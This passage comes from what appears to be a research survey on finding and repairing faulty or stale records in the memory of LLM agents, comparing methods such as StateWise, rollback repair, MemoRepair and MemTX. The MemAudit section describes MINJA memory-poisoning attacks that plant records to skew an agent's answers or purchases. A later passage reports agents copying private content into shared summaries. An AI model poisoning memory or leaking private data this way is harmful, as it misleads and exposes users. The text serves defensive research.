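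Distortions were the hardest to diagnose. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of them. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to the answering step. It eventually recovered 67% of distortions but identified the writing stage as the source in only 57%, so in at least a tenth of distortions it reached the right answer without ever tracing the error to the writing stage. The wrong record may then remain in memory and cause the same error again. Omissions showed the opposite pattern, as the model located 68% but recovered only 30%.

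Finding the cause of an ordinary failure requires checking more than the stored records. Jiang and colleagues found that 62% of the ordinary failures they traced began before the answering step, but more than half of these began in retrieval. When they ran MemDoctor without feedback on all 1,711 questions in the same benchmark, it corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers but made 44 of 1,244 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%.

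Some of the damage came from questions about things the conversation had never covered. The agent had correctly declined to answer them, but later rounds overturned the refusal. A second benchmark showed another weakness, on questions that ask for a count or a sum over several sessions. In 81% of the failures on such questions, the model listed the total itself as a fact to look for. No record states the total, so 18 of 22 such diagnoses attributed the failure to the writing stage, although a missing total doesn't mean any record is faulty.

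It is also unclear how much diagnosing the error helps beyond making a second attempt. Jiang and colleagues attached MemDoctor to two other memory systems and compared it with a form of Reflexion that reworded the search and answered again without locating the error. On the smaller benchmark, MemDoctor answered 6 more of the 195 questions correctly with one system and 4 more with the other. On the larger benchmark, it was half a point ahead with one system and half a point behind with the other. These comparisons measure only immediate answers, so they leave out any later benefit from a correctly repaired record or harm from a wrongly rewritten one.

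### Changing one record and planning again

MemDoctor can be misled when all the relevant memories contain the same false value, because it has no outside source to check. StateWise, from Peng and colleagues, checks the current workspace or asks the developer. It also starts before anything has gone wrong, whenever the agent proposes an action that affects something outside its memory. Simply giving an answer, such as "45 days", would not trigger it.

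The force-push example, in which a stored record wrongly marks a branch as unprotected, shows the steps.

1. Find the records behind the action. StateWise selects retrieved records that could bear on the proposal. For each one, it removes or changes that record, holds everything else fixed and has the agent plan again. If the agent no longer proposes a force push when the branch record changes, the action depends on that record.

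2. Check whether those records are valid. StateWise looks at each record's age, source, scope and any conflicting evidence. If doubt remains about something a program can observe, such as the branch's protection setting, it runs a read-only check. If the fact is a matter of the developer's intent, it asks the developer a specific question.

3. Save the correction. The new value replaces the old one for that branch only. The old record and the evidence against it remain as history.

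4. Plan again. The agent might now open a pull request, which proposes the change for review. StateWise checks this action too, and stops if the action fails the check or a record it depends on remains in doubt.

On the main set of 150 tasks, StateWise raised the share of correct and safe outcomes from 38.7% to 93.3%. On a second set of 150 corrupted cases, it scored 88.7%. CRITIC, a method that uses feedback from tools to correct a model's output, scored 48.0% on that set, with unsafe actions in 28.0% of cases.

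Peng and colleagues then removed one component at a time on the main set. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

| Component removed | Correct and safe outcomes (of 150) |
|---|---|
| None | 140 |
| Final check of the revised action | 136 |
| Planning again after the repair | 136 |
| Tying the correction to a record and scope | 99 |
| Finding the records behind the action | 60 |
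| Saving the correction | 25 |
| Checking whether the records are valid | 22 |
| All of StateWise | 58 |

When either the validity check or the saved correction was removed, the agent completed no operations, and its only successes were tasks where it was right to stop. Both versions did worse than the agent without StateWise, probably because StateWise blocks actions when it can't settle the records that support them.

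The result for finding the records is harder to interpret because removing that step also switched off the later repair of memory. The agent then did about as well as it did without StateWise. The 60 therefore measures the effect of the whole repair chain, not whether replanning is a good way to choose which records to check. A better test would compare the selective method with verifying every retrieved record, to see whether it does as well with fewer checks.

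### A record can drive an action and still be correct

The replanning step measures influence, while the next step tests validity. Peng and colleagues define influence as follows. Let P be the planner, T the task, S the retrieved records and a the proposed action. If Iᵣ(S) is the same set of records with only record r removed or changed, then r is decision-critical when

P(T, Iᵣ(S)) ≠ a.

A record r can meet this condition whether it is true or false. If the store still held the correct 30-day summary, the agent's correct answer would depend on that summary just as the wrong answer depends on the 45-day summary. Deleting every influential record would remove the information that makes an agent useful.

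Under one definition, a record is defective if its value differs from the currently valid one or if it doesn't apply to the task. A failure counts as caused by memory only if the record is defective, the agent would have acted differently with the valid record, and the outcome is wrong or unsafe. Rerunning the agent can test whether it would have acted differently, but the other two conditions need evidence about the world.

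A record from a trustworthy source can still be invalid. MemLineage, one of the methods that Peng and colleagues compared with StateWise, screens records by their origin and history. This can expose a record planted by an outsider, but if an agent correctly saved a setting last month and someone changed that setting yesterday, the saved record is outdated even though its origin is trustworthy.

A defective record can also appear to have no influence. In the airline case, two records mentioned Qantas, so a test that removes one record at a time could show no influence from either. When the replanning test is inconclusive, StateWise keeps some doubtful records for checking, but Peng and colleagues tested it with only one defective record per case.

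### Whether the correction lasts

The strongest evidence here that finding and correcting a record can prevent an error from returning comes from the sequences of four related tasks, where only the memory store carried over between tasks. The counts below are calculated from the reported percentages for 32 sequences.

| Set-up | First task correct (of 32) | Later tasks correct (of 96) | Sequences with all later tasks correct (of 32) |
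|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record from the start | 30 | 88 | 28 |
| Corrupted record, no repair | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No memory | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MemLineage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Safety Sentry (reviews risky actions) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Ask-or-Assume (asks when uncertain) | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| StateWise | 29 | 89 | 29 |

With StateWise, all 7 of the later failures fell within 3 sequences, so at most 3 of the 29 sequences that began with a correct task (about 10%) had a later failure. The number could be zero, because the first task also failed in 3 sequences, and the published totals don't show whether these were the same 3.

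The corrected record came up in 97.9% of later retrievals, so most of the 7 failures probably had another cause. The agent also failed 8 later tasks when its record had been correct from the start.

This test is more demanding in one respect than the recurrence test by Wang and colleagues, which repeats a single question once. But the conditions were favourable because each case had a single planted defect, a simulated developer answered StateWise's questions, and a program or that developer could settle the facts. The sequences also leave out a version of StateWise that corrects the current plan without saving the correction. Including one would show more directly how much the saved record contributes.

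### Auditing the store after an attack

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a memory store that an attacker has already poisoned. The poisoning uses an existing attack called MINJA, which plants harmful records through ordinary conversations with the agent. In one version, the records make the agent give shifted answer labels to multiple-choice questions that contain the word "food". In the other, they lead a shopping agent to buy a particular brand when the user asks for a toothbrush.

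MemAudit starts from harmful events that someone has already observed. For each record m that the agent retrieved, it removes m, runs the agent again and calculates

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ),

where q is the user's request, y the original output, y₋ₘ the output without m, and h a harm score of 1 or 0. It adds these scores over all the events. Separately, it looks for records that contradict others on similar subjects. It then combines the two signals, giving influence a weight of 0.6 and contradiction 0.4, and deletes the records with the highest scores.

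After the deletions, Tan and colleagues reran the same tasks on the cleaned store, so the experiment partly tests whether the failure returns. With GPT-4o, the attack's success rate on the multiple-choice questions fell from 70% to 0%. Deleting the same number of records at random left it at 74%. Choosing records by influence alone left it at 32%, and by contradiction alone at 46%.

The 0% attack success rates depend heavily on the weight given to influence. When that weight was 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, between 19% and 40% of attacks still succeeded across the three models and two tasks. Tan and colleagues do not describe using separate cases to choose the weight, so 0.6 may work best partly because it suits the cases they tested. Their DeepSeek results are also inconsistent. With a fifth of the store poisoned, one table gives a 10% attack success rate after the audit, and another gives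 0% for the same setting.

The method fails when poisoned records can support one another. As in the airline problem, but on a larger scale, removing one record changes little because others produce the same harm. The poisoned records also no longer stand out as contradictions. On the multiple-choice task with GPT-4o, the attack's success rate after the audit rose from 0% to 60% when the share of poisoned records in the store rose from 20% to 25%.

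MemAudit doesn't need labels showing which records are poisoned, but its harm score in these tests is based on detecting the attack's own answer labels or target product. An auditor who knew only that something had gone wrong would have a harder task. The method also deletes records without replacing them or tracing what the agent derived from them. Deletion works well against records an attacker added, because the agent never needed them, but it can't restore a correct value.

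### Tracing a log back to a step

Running the agent again for every suspect record takes a lot of computation. *AgentTrace* (Wang, 2026) instead analyses the log of a failed run without calling a language model. Wang designed the method for teams of agents. It links consecutive steps by the same agent, messages between agents, and steps that produce or use the same data. It then follows these links backward from the visible error and ranks the earlier steps by features such as their position in the log and number of connections.

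On 550 artificial failures, AgentTrace ranked the true cause first in 94.9% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-4 reading the whole log. But position features alone reached 87.3%, and 60% of the planted bugs were in the second or third step, so a method can score well on this benchmark by learning where bugs tend to be. Each case also had only one planted cause, but 12 of the 28 cases that AgentTrace got wrong had more than one plausible cause.

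AgentTrace identifies a step in a run but does not repair the error. For a memory error, the trace may end at the step where the agent read the 45-day summary, because the agent wrote that summary in an earlier session, which has a separate log. An investigator would still have to find out whether the summary was wrong and what should replace it.

*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) extends tracing across sessions by recording how each memory operation uses and changes information. The researchers collected 160 real failures from four memory systems, and team members identified the earliest faulty operation in each. A model with access to the correct answer then searched the recorded links or operations for the fault. The best version, using GPT-5.4, identified the right operation in 46.25% of cases, compared with 18.75% when the model read the whole log at once.

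Accuracy for that version ranged from 87.5% on a system that simply retrieves past text to 7.5% on one that puts the whole history into the context window. Even with the correct answer available, real failures were much harder to trace than AgentTrace's artificial ones, although the two tests differ too much to compare directly. Deng and colleagues used the diagnoses to rewrite the memory systems' prompts, which raised task performance by up to 7.62 percentage points. Better prompts may prevent similar errors, but they don't correct a faulty record already in the store.

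### Reruns that differ without any change to memory

A log can show that the agent read a record before it failed, but not that the record caused the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that showing causation requires an experiment in which one restores the agent's situation at some point in the run, changes only the suspected part of its history, and lets it continue. Deng and colleagues' MemTrace does not meet this standard. They define the faulty operation as one whose correction would have made the answer correct, but they judge this by reasoning because they consider replaying every later step too expensive.

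Even an actual rerun can mislead if it starts from an incomplete snapshot. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and followed a fixed plan from each one. Restored copies of the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Restoring that position made every copy match the original.

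The experiment didn't use a language model, and the final outcome stayed the same in every case, so it doesn't show how often such differences lead to a wrong diagnosis. It does expose a weakness in MemAudit's influence score, which compares the original output with a rerun without the record. If the agent would have answered differently on a second attempt anyway, the score still counts the change as the removed record's influence. The comparison would be fairer if the agent were also rerun with every record in place.

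In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) accounts for chance by repeating a step many times and comparing the range of outcomes before and after a change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the method only on two synthetic models with known causes. Peng and colleagues warn that a test of influence must allow for random variation in the planner. In StateWise, a false alarm from this test may lead only to an unnecessary check, because the method changes a record only after finding evidence against it. MemAudit deletes records without such a check.

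## How is contaminated state separated from state worth keeping?

Suppose a detector has identified the 45-day summary as the fault in the refund-window case. Everything the agent did after writing that summary is suspect, but much of it may be sound. A repair can fail by keeping something that still contains the false figure or by discarding something true. Rollback repair, from Wang and colleagues, tends to keep later work, while MemoRepair, from Zhao and colleagues, tends to discard it.

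### From the log to a graph

Rollback repair begins by turning the session into a graph in which every user message, logged step and memory is a node. Each link points from a source to whatever depended on it. The links come from identifiers that the agent saved as it ran, so this stage needs no language model and no judgment about what went wrong.

| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Initiate | User message | First step of that turn |
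| Support | Memory | Step that relied on it |
| Cite | Any cited item | Step that cites it |
| Produce | Step | Memory it wrote |
| Delete, update, consolidate | Memory | Step that changed or retired it |
| Supersede | Old memory | Its replacement |
| Derive | Source memory | Memory made from it |
| Chain | Step | Next step in the log |

A chain link records only that one step followed another, and rollback repair ignores these links when it traces damage. For example, if the agent reads the 45-day summary and then looks up an unrelated support ticket, the lookup comes later in the log but does not depend on the summary.

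For each faulty memory m, tracing needs a starting point, r(m). If m is a stale record that survived a failed update, merge or deletion, the starting point is that failed step. Otherwise it is the step that wrote m. A wrong-user record usually has no such step in the log, so tracing starts from the record itself. The method then follows the links forward and collects everything it can reach:

A₀ = the union of Reach(r(m)) over every faulty memory m in F.

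F is the set of memories the detector named, and A₀ is the set of suspects, which is deliberately too large. Program slicing, a debugging technique from the 1980s, uses similar reasoning to find the statements in a program that affect a particular value. Wang and colleagues credit program slicing, database provenance and transaction rollback, and don't claim that the tracing itself is new.

### The support rule and the repair plan

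Some suspects also rest on good evidence. A claim about an order's status might cite both the 45-day summary and a fresh order lookup, and the lookup alone would be enough. Rollback repair therefore looks at what each suspect claim, plan, answer or memory write v cites directly:

TrustedSupport(v) is true if v cites some source p, where p is not in F, not in A₀ and not a user message.

When the method checks a step, it doesn't count user messages as support, because they prompt the step without confirming it. A tool call gets the same verdict as the plan behind it, and an observation gets the same verdict as its tool call. A suspect that passes can't count as support for another suspect, so two contaminated claims can't be used to clear each other. For derived memories, the method searches further back through the provenance and does count user messages as support.

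A planner with fixed rules then decides what to do:

1. It deletes every memory in F.

2. It quarantines an unsupported derived memory if that memory repeats a detail specific to the fault. Such a detail is a number, date, identifier or status term that appears in the faulty record but in no clean active memory and no clean source of the derived memory.

3. It invalidates every unsupported step in the log, so that later steps can't use its output as evidence.

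4. It chooses the steps to rerun: the step that wrote the faulty memory, the invalidated steps that could have affected the final answer, any other invalidated steps that these need, and the final answer itself.

The agent reruns the chosen steps in their original order, using the cleaned store and the sound steps as fixed context. The planner follows chain links when deciding which steps could have affected the answer, as a precaution against missing a step.

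The quarantine rule can miss an unsupported note when a sound record shares a detail with the faulty summary. For example, if a sound warranty record also contains "45 days", that number is no longer specific to the fault. An unsupported note that gives the refund window as 45 days would then stay active, unless it repeated another detail found only in the faulty summary.

### The refund-window case, repaired

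Tracing starts at the update that replaced the 30-day summary with the 45-day one and reaches the 21 items already described. Five of these items are memories, and four of them pass the support check. The fifth is the faulty summary, which can never pass. The later claims and answers that were based on it remain unsupported.

The check also clears the update step, even though that step changed 30 days to 45, because the rule covers only what a step cites. The update cited sound evidence, but the agent recorded it incorrectly. The planner reruns the update only because it always reruns a step that wrote a faulty memory.

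The planner deletes the 45-day summary and reruns the update, which this time writes 30 days. It then reruns the steps that led to the final answer. At least one unsupported step did not affect the answer, so it stays invalid and the agent doesn't rerun it.

The four cleared memories remain in the store. Wang and colleagues don't give the text of these memories, so some may still mention 45 days even though they passed the check.

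### How a contaminated item passes

As an invented example, suppose the agent had also claimed, "Order ORD00169 has shipped and the customer can return it within 45 days," citing the 45-day summary and an order lookup. The summary is in F. The lookup never depended on the summary, so it is in neither F nor A₀, and it isn't a user message. TrustedSupport is therefore true and the repair keeps the whole claim, although the lookup confirms only that the order has shipped. The repair then passes the claim to the agent as sound context, and the agent may save the 45-day return period again.

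Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In their example, a travel plan that sets both a destination and a budget survives because one unaffected source supports the destination.

Any active memory that the detector has not named also counts as trusted under the rule. In the ServiceNow case, the error began in the raw evidence. If the detector had named only the compact answer, any suspect claim that cited the raw evidence would have passed.

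Wang and colleagues measured how well each method separates contaminated claims from sound ones. For each run, they labelled the claims that the fault had affected and compared them with the claims each method invalidated. The resulting F1 score is 1 when the two sets match and falls when a method misses affected claims or discards sound ones.

| Method | Main benchmark (150 cases) | Adapted benchmark (50 cases) |
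|---|---|---|
| LLM-judge repair | 0.946 | 0.369 |
| AgentTrace-style | 0.853 | 0.603 |
| Rollback repair | 0.566 | 0.669 |

On the main benchmark, LLM-judge repair, in which a language model reads the failed run, separated contaminated state from state worth keeping far better than rollback repair, which follows links. Rollback repair did better on the adapted benchmark, where LLM-judge repair probably failed to produce a valid plan in many cases.

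It isn't clear from the score alone whether rollback repair kept too many claims or discarded too many. When the support check was switched off, so that every suspect claim became invalid, the score fell to 0.507. It follows from the two scores that no more than about a quarter of the claims the check had kept were contaminated. The lenient rule was therefore usually right about the claims it kept, though it may have let through a fair number of bad ones.

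A repair can sort claims badly without the error returning. Rollback repair scored only 0.341 on poisoned cases, yet none of the poisoned cases it recovered failed again. The recurrence test loads only the memory store, so a bad claim left in the log can't affect the result unless the agent has saved it to memory. The rule matters more for derived memories, and it kept 141 of the 143 it was applied to.

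### Parts and alternatives

The rule is flawed because, when a claim cites two sources, the graph's links don't record whether each source is enough to establish the claim or both are needed. If either is enough, the claim still holds after one is removed, but if both are needed, removing either leaves the claim without sufficient support.

Truth maintenance systems, which date from work by Doyle in 1979, do record this. According to *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of research on belief change, such a system marks each belief IN or OUT and stores its justifications, which specify the combinations of other beliefs that support it. A belief stays IN as long as at least one complete combination holds. In the invented example, the summary and the lookup would together form a single justification, so the system would mark the claim OUT if the summary were lost. But a truth maintenance system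 gets its justifications from the program that does the reasoning, and a language model that cites two records seldom specifies what each contributes.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, treat every source as necessary. Their agents publish software and other objects, but only those that pass a verification check. A library passes only if the model it uses passes, and the model passes only if the key that signed it is valid. If someone revokes the key, the revocation notice names only the key, and the agent may still have an old record that the library passed.

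The Tether system records the exact versions each verdict depends on. It withdraws the verdict if any of those versions fails or if the store refers to a newer one. Agents with Tether published 0.3% of the objects that had failed because of a dependency. Agents with the same memory but no links between verdicts and versions published 62%. Withdrawing every stored verdict after any failure was equally safe, but the agent then rechecked almost every unaffected object.

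That strict rule suits verification, where every component has to be valid. For ordinary memories it would often discard too much, because it would delete a fact that two records independently confirm as soon as one of them proved invalid.

StateGraph, the system in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, has a language model judge whether each link between records is a strict dependence or a weaker one. Suppose a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent records that a review at 3 pm is feasible. The user later mentions a flight that afternoon. The model has already considered whether the review would still be feasible if the user were no longer free. If the review would not be feasible, the dependence is strict, and the review record loses its current status unless other current, independent and sufficient evidence supports it. A record can't support itself through a circle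 of other records. If the dependence is weaker and nothing else supports the record, StateGraph marks it as uncertain.

Requiring sufficient evidence would catch the invented claim, because an order lookup does not show what the refund window is. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote themselves, StateGraph beat their version of CUPMem at finding affected records, by 6.9 percentage points when the effects went one link deep and by 26.0 points when they went three or more links deep. However, a model both finds the links and judges the evidence, so its mistakes carry over into the repair.

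*PACMI*, by Wang, Liu and colleagues, also has a status between keeping and discarding. It marks a claim as "needs verification" if the claim rests on a superseded record. The agent can still retrieve the claim, which ranks slightly lower. Wrong answers rose from 3 to 11 out of 300 when these labels no longer spread to dependent records, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Storing facts separately avoids some of the difficulty. In the hospital study by Chu, each extracted fact has one parent document. One test revoked a misfiled pharmacy record whose drug also appeared in a valid record, so the agent had to keep that drug on its list. It did so for 18 or 19 of the 20 patients in every combination of two models and four set-ups. The set-up with no memory did no better, so the few omissions probably had little to do with the repair. If the refund window and the order status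 were separate records, a repair could likewise delete one without changing the other.

### Withdrawing everything first

MemoRepair has no support rule. It assumes that every descendant of a faulty record is unsafe until something has replaced it:

1. It withdraws the whole affected set C(F), the faulty records and everything reachable from them, so that the agent can't retrieve any of it.

2. It picks a way to rebuild each descendant. It can recompute a cached result, have a model rewrite a summary or procedure, or update a fine-tuned model. It may build only from records outside the affected set, newly supplied corrections, and descendants that it has already rebuilt. If these aren't enough, the descendant is gone for good.

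3. It validates each replacement. Depending on the type, it repeats the computation, checks the format and the effect on tasks, or runs a procedure in an isolated environment.

4. It publishes a replacement only if that replacement passes and every rebuilt item it relies on has passed too. (A further rule skips repairs that cost more than they seem to be worth.)

Suppose a case note was derived from the 45-day summary, and a returns procedure was derived from the note. If the rebuilt note fails validation, a procedure rebuilt from it also stays out of service, even if the procedure would pass its own test. MemoRepair would also withdraw the four memories that rollback repair kept in the refund-window case, and each would have to pass validation before being used again.

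When no links are missing, MemoRepair's first step alone guarantees its 0% exposure. A policy that withdraws everything and rebuilds nothing also scores 0%, so the figure doesn't measure the quality of the replacements.

A more informative measure is the share of descendants restored, excluding those already marked for permanent removal. The table shows this share for a version Zhao and colleagues tested that attempts every repair it can, regardless of cost.

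| Change | ToolBench (tool use) | MemoryArena (long tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 24.6% | 5.5% |
| Correction | 48.8% | 35.6% |
| Tool migration | 38.7% | 18.4% |

Even in the best setting, more than half of these descendants stayed out of service. Deletions are the hardest to recover from because many descendants need the deleted record as an input, whereas a correction supplies a new value to rebuild from.

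Databases have an easier version of this problem. A database can save the result of a query, such as total sales per month, as a view, and update the view when the underlying rows change. Zhao and colleagues cite work on this updating, known as view maintenance, as a precursor. Xu and colleagues point out that view maintenance benefits from invalidation because rebuilding a view is deterministic, meaning that the same query on the same rows always gives the same result. A model that rewrites a summary, however, may introduce a new mistake.

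Validating replacements is therefore important, and partial checks do poorly. Checking only format had a false-pass rate of 88.6%, and checking only task performance had a rate of 29.8%. The full set of checks reduced the rate to 0%, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a replacement can pass and still be wrong in some later context.

Withdrawing the affected memories first also leaves the agent without them during the repair. Skipping that step roughly halved the repair time, but the memories stayed in use until the repair finished.

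Some replacements fail, and a system could easily lose track of them. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) proposes keeping a list of failed checks, so that the next revision would cover the descendants of items that failed earlier as well as those of items that just changed. This extends truth maintenance from beliefs that have lost their support to unfinished repairs.

### What a missing link hides

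Rollback repair and MemoRepair can act only on items they can reach through links. Suppose the 45-day summary led to a case note, the note led to a returns procedure, and the procedure led to two saved replies. If the link between the summary and the note is missing, the repair stops at the summary, and the note, the procedure and both replies stay in service. If instead the only missing link were the one to a single reply, the repair would miss only that reply.

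Wang, Wu and colleagues dropped some of Tether's links, much as Zhao and colleagues had done with MemoRepair's, and measured the share of failing objects that the agent published even though something upstream had failed.

| Links lost | MemoRepair: affected artifacts still exposed | Tether: failing objects published |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | – |
| 1% | 17.7% | – |
| 2% | 34.2% | – |
| 5% | 61.8% | 5.8% |
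| 10% | – | 10.5% |
| 20% | – | 21.2% |

When 5% of links are lost, MemoRepair's exposure is about twelve times that share, while Tether's failures are roughly in proportion to it. The two measures differ, and an agent with Tether can still run a check before it publishes, but chain length probably explains much of the gap. Tether's figures would fit chains of only one or two links, compared with about 19 for MemoRepair's. An agent that has been summarising its own summaries for a year may be closer to MemoRepair's case.

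Agents record fewer provenance links when users explain dependencies separately from the verification request, so real provenance doesn't lose links at random. In most of the Tether tests, users explained what an object depended on in the same message that asked the agent to verify it. The agent then recorded nearly every link and published 0.6% of failing objects. When the explanation came in a separate session before the verification, the agent recorded 84.0% of the links and published 9.4% of failing objects. When it came in a later session, those figures were 65.8% and 22.1%.

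Almost all of these failures came from broken chains. The agent published 40 of 81 failing objects when a link was missing, compared with 1 of 370 when the chain was complete. Wang, Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still verify everything if even one bad publication is unacceptable.

The records can omit failures as well as links. When a weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, kept the records, the agent published 411 objects that had failed because of something upstream. A link was missing in 210 of these cases. In the other 201, the agent had never recorded the original failure, so there was nothing for the links to pass on.

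### Holding unconfirmed beliefs back

Repair is easier if fewer false beliefs spread. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows the database idea of a transaction, in which changes stay provisional until the system commits them. A new record begins as tentative, and other agents sharing the store can't normally read it. Before committing the record, MemTX checks the record's evidence and period of validity, compares it with conflicting records, and confirms that none of the records it was derived from is being withdrawn. Irreversible tool calls, such as refunds, must wait while certain tentative records are pending.

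If a committed belief later proves wrong, MemTX traces everything recorded as derived from it. It revokes derived beliefs and quarantines derived summaries until it can rebuild them. It marks reversible tool actions for compensation and logs irreversible ones, such as a refund already paid, as effects that have already reached the outside world.

Li and colleagues tested MemTX with five language models. In 24 refund episodes per model, MemTX never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, and none of the eight rival methods did so on every model. MemTX also completed the most tasks on a 90-case benchmark with four of the models. With GPT-5.5, the strongest model, a rival completed 77.8% and MemTX 75.6%, effectively a tie.

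MemTX also depends on links that the agent declares. In one group of harder tests, an agent copied private content into a shared summary and then acted on it. All nine methods failed every case in this group with every model. With GPT-5.5, the agent didn't name the private record as a source when it made the copy, so the permission check had nothing to inspect. A later repair would also miss a false refund window copied this way, because MemTX repairs only recorded derivations.

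## How much recomputation does it take to keep an error from returning?

After a repair separates contaminated state from sound state, the agent still has to redo some of its work, and each redone step usually requires another model call. Wang and colleagues tested two amounts of recomputation. In selective replay, the normal form of rollback repair, the agent reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs. In broad replay, it deletes and quarantines the same memories but reruns every memory read, claim, plan, tool call and memory write in the log, along with the last answer.

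On GPT-4o, broad replay cut recurrence from 26.6% to 7.1% but used more than four times as many tokens. The table also includes LLM-judge repair and two reduced versions of rollback repair. Calls and tokens are averages per case and exclude the work of detecting the faulty record. Case counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method | Steps rerun | Model calls | Tokens | Recovered (of 150) | Recurrence | Lasting repairs (of 150) |
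|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective replay | 12.3% | 5.70 | 12,698 | 128 | 26.6% | 94 |
| Selective, no support check | 15.4% | 6.51 | 12,954 | 132 | 26.5% | 97 |
| Selective, no planner | 15.2% | 9.19 | 14,969 | 107 | 43.0% | 61 |
| LLM-judge repair | 21.7% | 9.80 | 28,175 | 116 | 12.1% | 102 |
| Broad replay | 75.5% | 24.01 | 55,018 | 126 | 7.1% | 117 |

Selective and broad replay start from the same cleaned store, so the gain from broad replay must come from what the agent writes while rerunning the log. With selective replay, 25 stale cases failed again, compared with only 9 cases of any kind with broad replay. This fits the idea that missing records cause many recurrences, since rerunning the whole log gives the agent another chance to save facts such as the traveller's switch to business class. The published results don't divide the 9 by type of fault, so this explanation remains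 an inference.

Which steps the agent reruns matters more than how many. Under selective replay, the agent reran 15.4% of steps in stale cases, the largest share for any fault, yet errors returned most often in those cases. For summary drift, it reran only 8.4% of steps, and errors returned in 15.8% of recovered cases.

### The price of one more lasting repair

Over 150 cases, broad replay produces 23 more lasting repairs than selective replay. It also takes about 2,750 more model calls and 6.35 million more tokens, which is about 119 calls and 276,000 tokens for each additional lasting repair.

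Earlier gains take far fewer tokens. AgentTrace-style repair uses 10,509 tokens per case and produces 60 lasting repairs. Switching from it to selective replay adds 34 lasting repairs, at about 9,700 tokens per added repair.

Whether 276,000 tokens is too much depends on what a repeated error costs. Let t be the extra tokens that broad replay uses per case, p the price of a token, g the additional share of cases that stay repaired, and H the expected cost of leaving one case without a lasting repair. Broad replay is worth its price when

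gH > tp, or H > (t/g)p.

Here t is 42,320 and g is 23/150, so t/g is about 276,000. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, the threshold is about 55 cents. If a wrong answer about a refund window costs a shop $5 in staff time, broad replay pays for itself when there is more than about an 11% chance that the customer will ask again, but it probably never pays for itself for a film recommendation.

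The threshold is rough because it comes from one run. Treating the two sets of results as independent samples gives a 95% range for g of about 5 to 26 percentage points, so each additional lasting repair could take between about 170,000 and 820,000 tokens. The calculation also ignores delay and the cost of the tool calls themselves.

Broad replay may be less efficient on other models. Wang and colleagues tested it only on GPT-4o, where selective replay left 34 recurrences. Selective replay left 10 on Gemini-3.6-Flash and 6 on Qwen3.6-27B. If broad replay needed as many extra tokens on those models as on GPT-4o, and prevented every remaining recurrence without recovering any more answers, it would use about 635,000 extra tokens per prevented recurrence on Gemini and more than a million on Qwen.

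LLM-judge repair is a middle option only on GPT-4o, where it produces 8 more lasting repairs than selective replay and uses about 290,000 tokens for each additional one. A difference of 8 repairs could be chance. On Gemini and Qwen, it makes more model calls than selective replay and produces fewer lasting repairs.

An agent could use fewer tokens by repairing selectively, asking the question again from the repaired store, and replaying broadly only if the new answer disagrees with the corrected one. Rerunning a single turn takes roughly 6,500 tokens, judging by the number a full memory reset uses. With 34 of 128 recovered cases failing the check, this policy would average about 31,000 tokens per case, a little over half as many as broad replay. Nobody has tested it, and it would work only where someone has confirmed the corrected answer. It would also miss errors that appear only when a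 later question is worded differently.

### Rerunning the right steps

Discarding and redoing everything suspect worked much worse than using a planner to choose what to roll back. When Wang and colleagues removed the rollback planner, the agent reran every affected claim, plan, answer, tool call and memory write, and quarantined every derived memory that the fault might have reached. Recovery fell from 85.3% to 71.3%, recurrence rose to 43.0%, and model calls increased by 61%.

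The agent made 97 lasting repairs without the support check, when it still had the planner to choose and order the work, but only 61 without the planner. In both cases it treated every suspect claim as unsupported and reran almost the same share of steps, so invalidating more claims doesn't seem to explain the lower number. One possible reason is that the planner also reruns the memory reads that feed a rerun step, so the step works from the repaired store. The list of steps the agent reran without the planner doesn't include those reads. The experiment removed several rules at once, so it can't show which one mattered.

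With only the support check removed, three more repairs lasted, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent also used 2% more tokens and lost 1.4% of its sound memories.

The shopping price case shows when a repair has to include a tool call. If a repair only deleted the poisoned price for StoreC, the agent would recommend StoreB again, because StoreB's price of $66.95 is lower than the $67.00 at StoreA, the only other shop left. The remaining records would all be correct, but StoreC's true price, which is lower still, would be missing. Rollback repair finds that price only because it calls the price-comparison tool again. Every other method failed this case, including LLM-judge repair, which deleted the poisoned price but did not recover the correct one.

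An agent needs to rerun a tool call when its answer depends on the result and it has no trustworthy copy of it. In the refund-window case, the agent didn't need to call a tool because it could reread its earlier evidence, which still contained the 30-day figure.

Calling a tool again can also change a correct answer. A price comparison returns today's prices, which answer a question about the best current price but not one about what the customer paid last month.

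### Rewriting can damage sound memories

Broad replay also reruns the steps that wrote correct memories, and the model may introduce mistakes when it rewrites them. In the puzzle experiment by Zhang and colleagues, repeated rewriting cut accuracy by almost half.

A larger version of the experiment, repeated ten times, makes chance an unlikely explanation. GPT-5.4 attempted 33 puzzles, all of which it had solved without memory in at least one of ten runs. Its average accuracy without memory was 58.5%. With a memory it had rewritten during one pass over the puzzles, its accuracy was 55.1%. After ten passes, its accuracy was 38.5%, and it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten runs.

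To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues gave the model the same material in the same order but restricted how it could update its memory.

| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only adds entries, and sees the earlier ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes entries, but never edits them | 64.0% |
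| Only adds entries, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original examples and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

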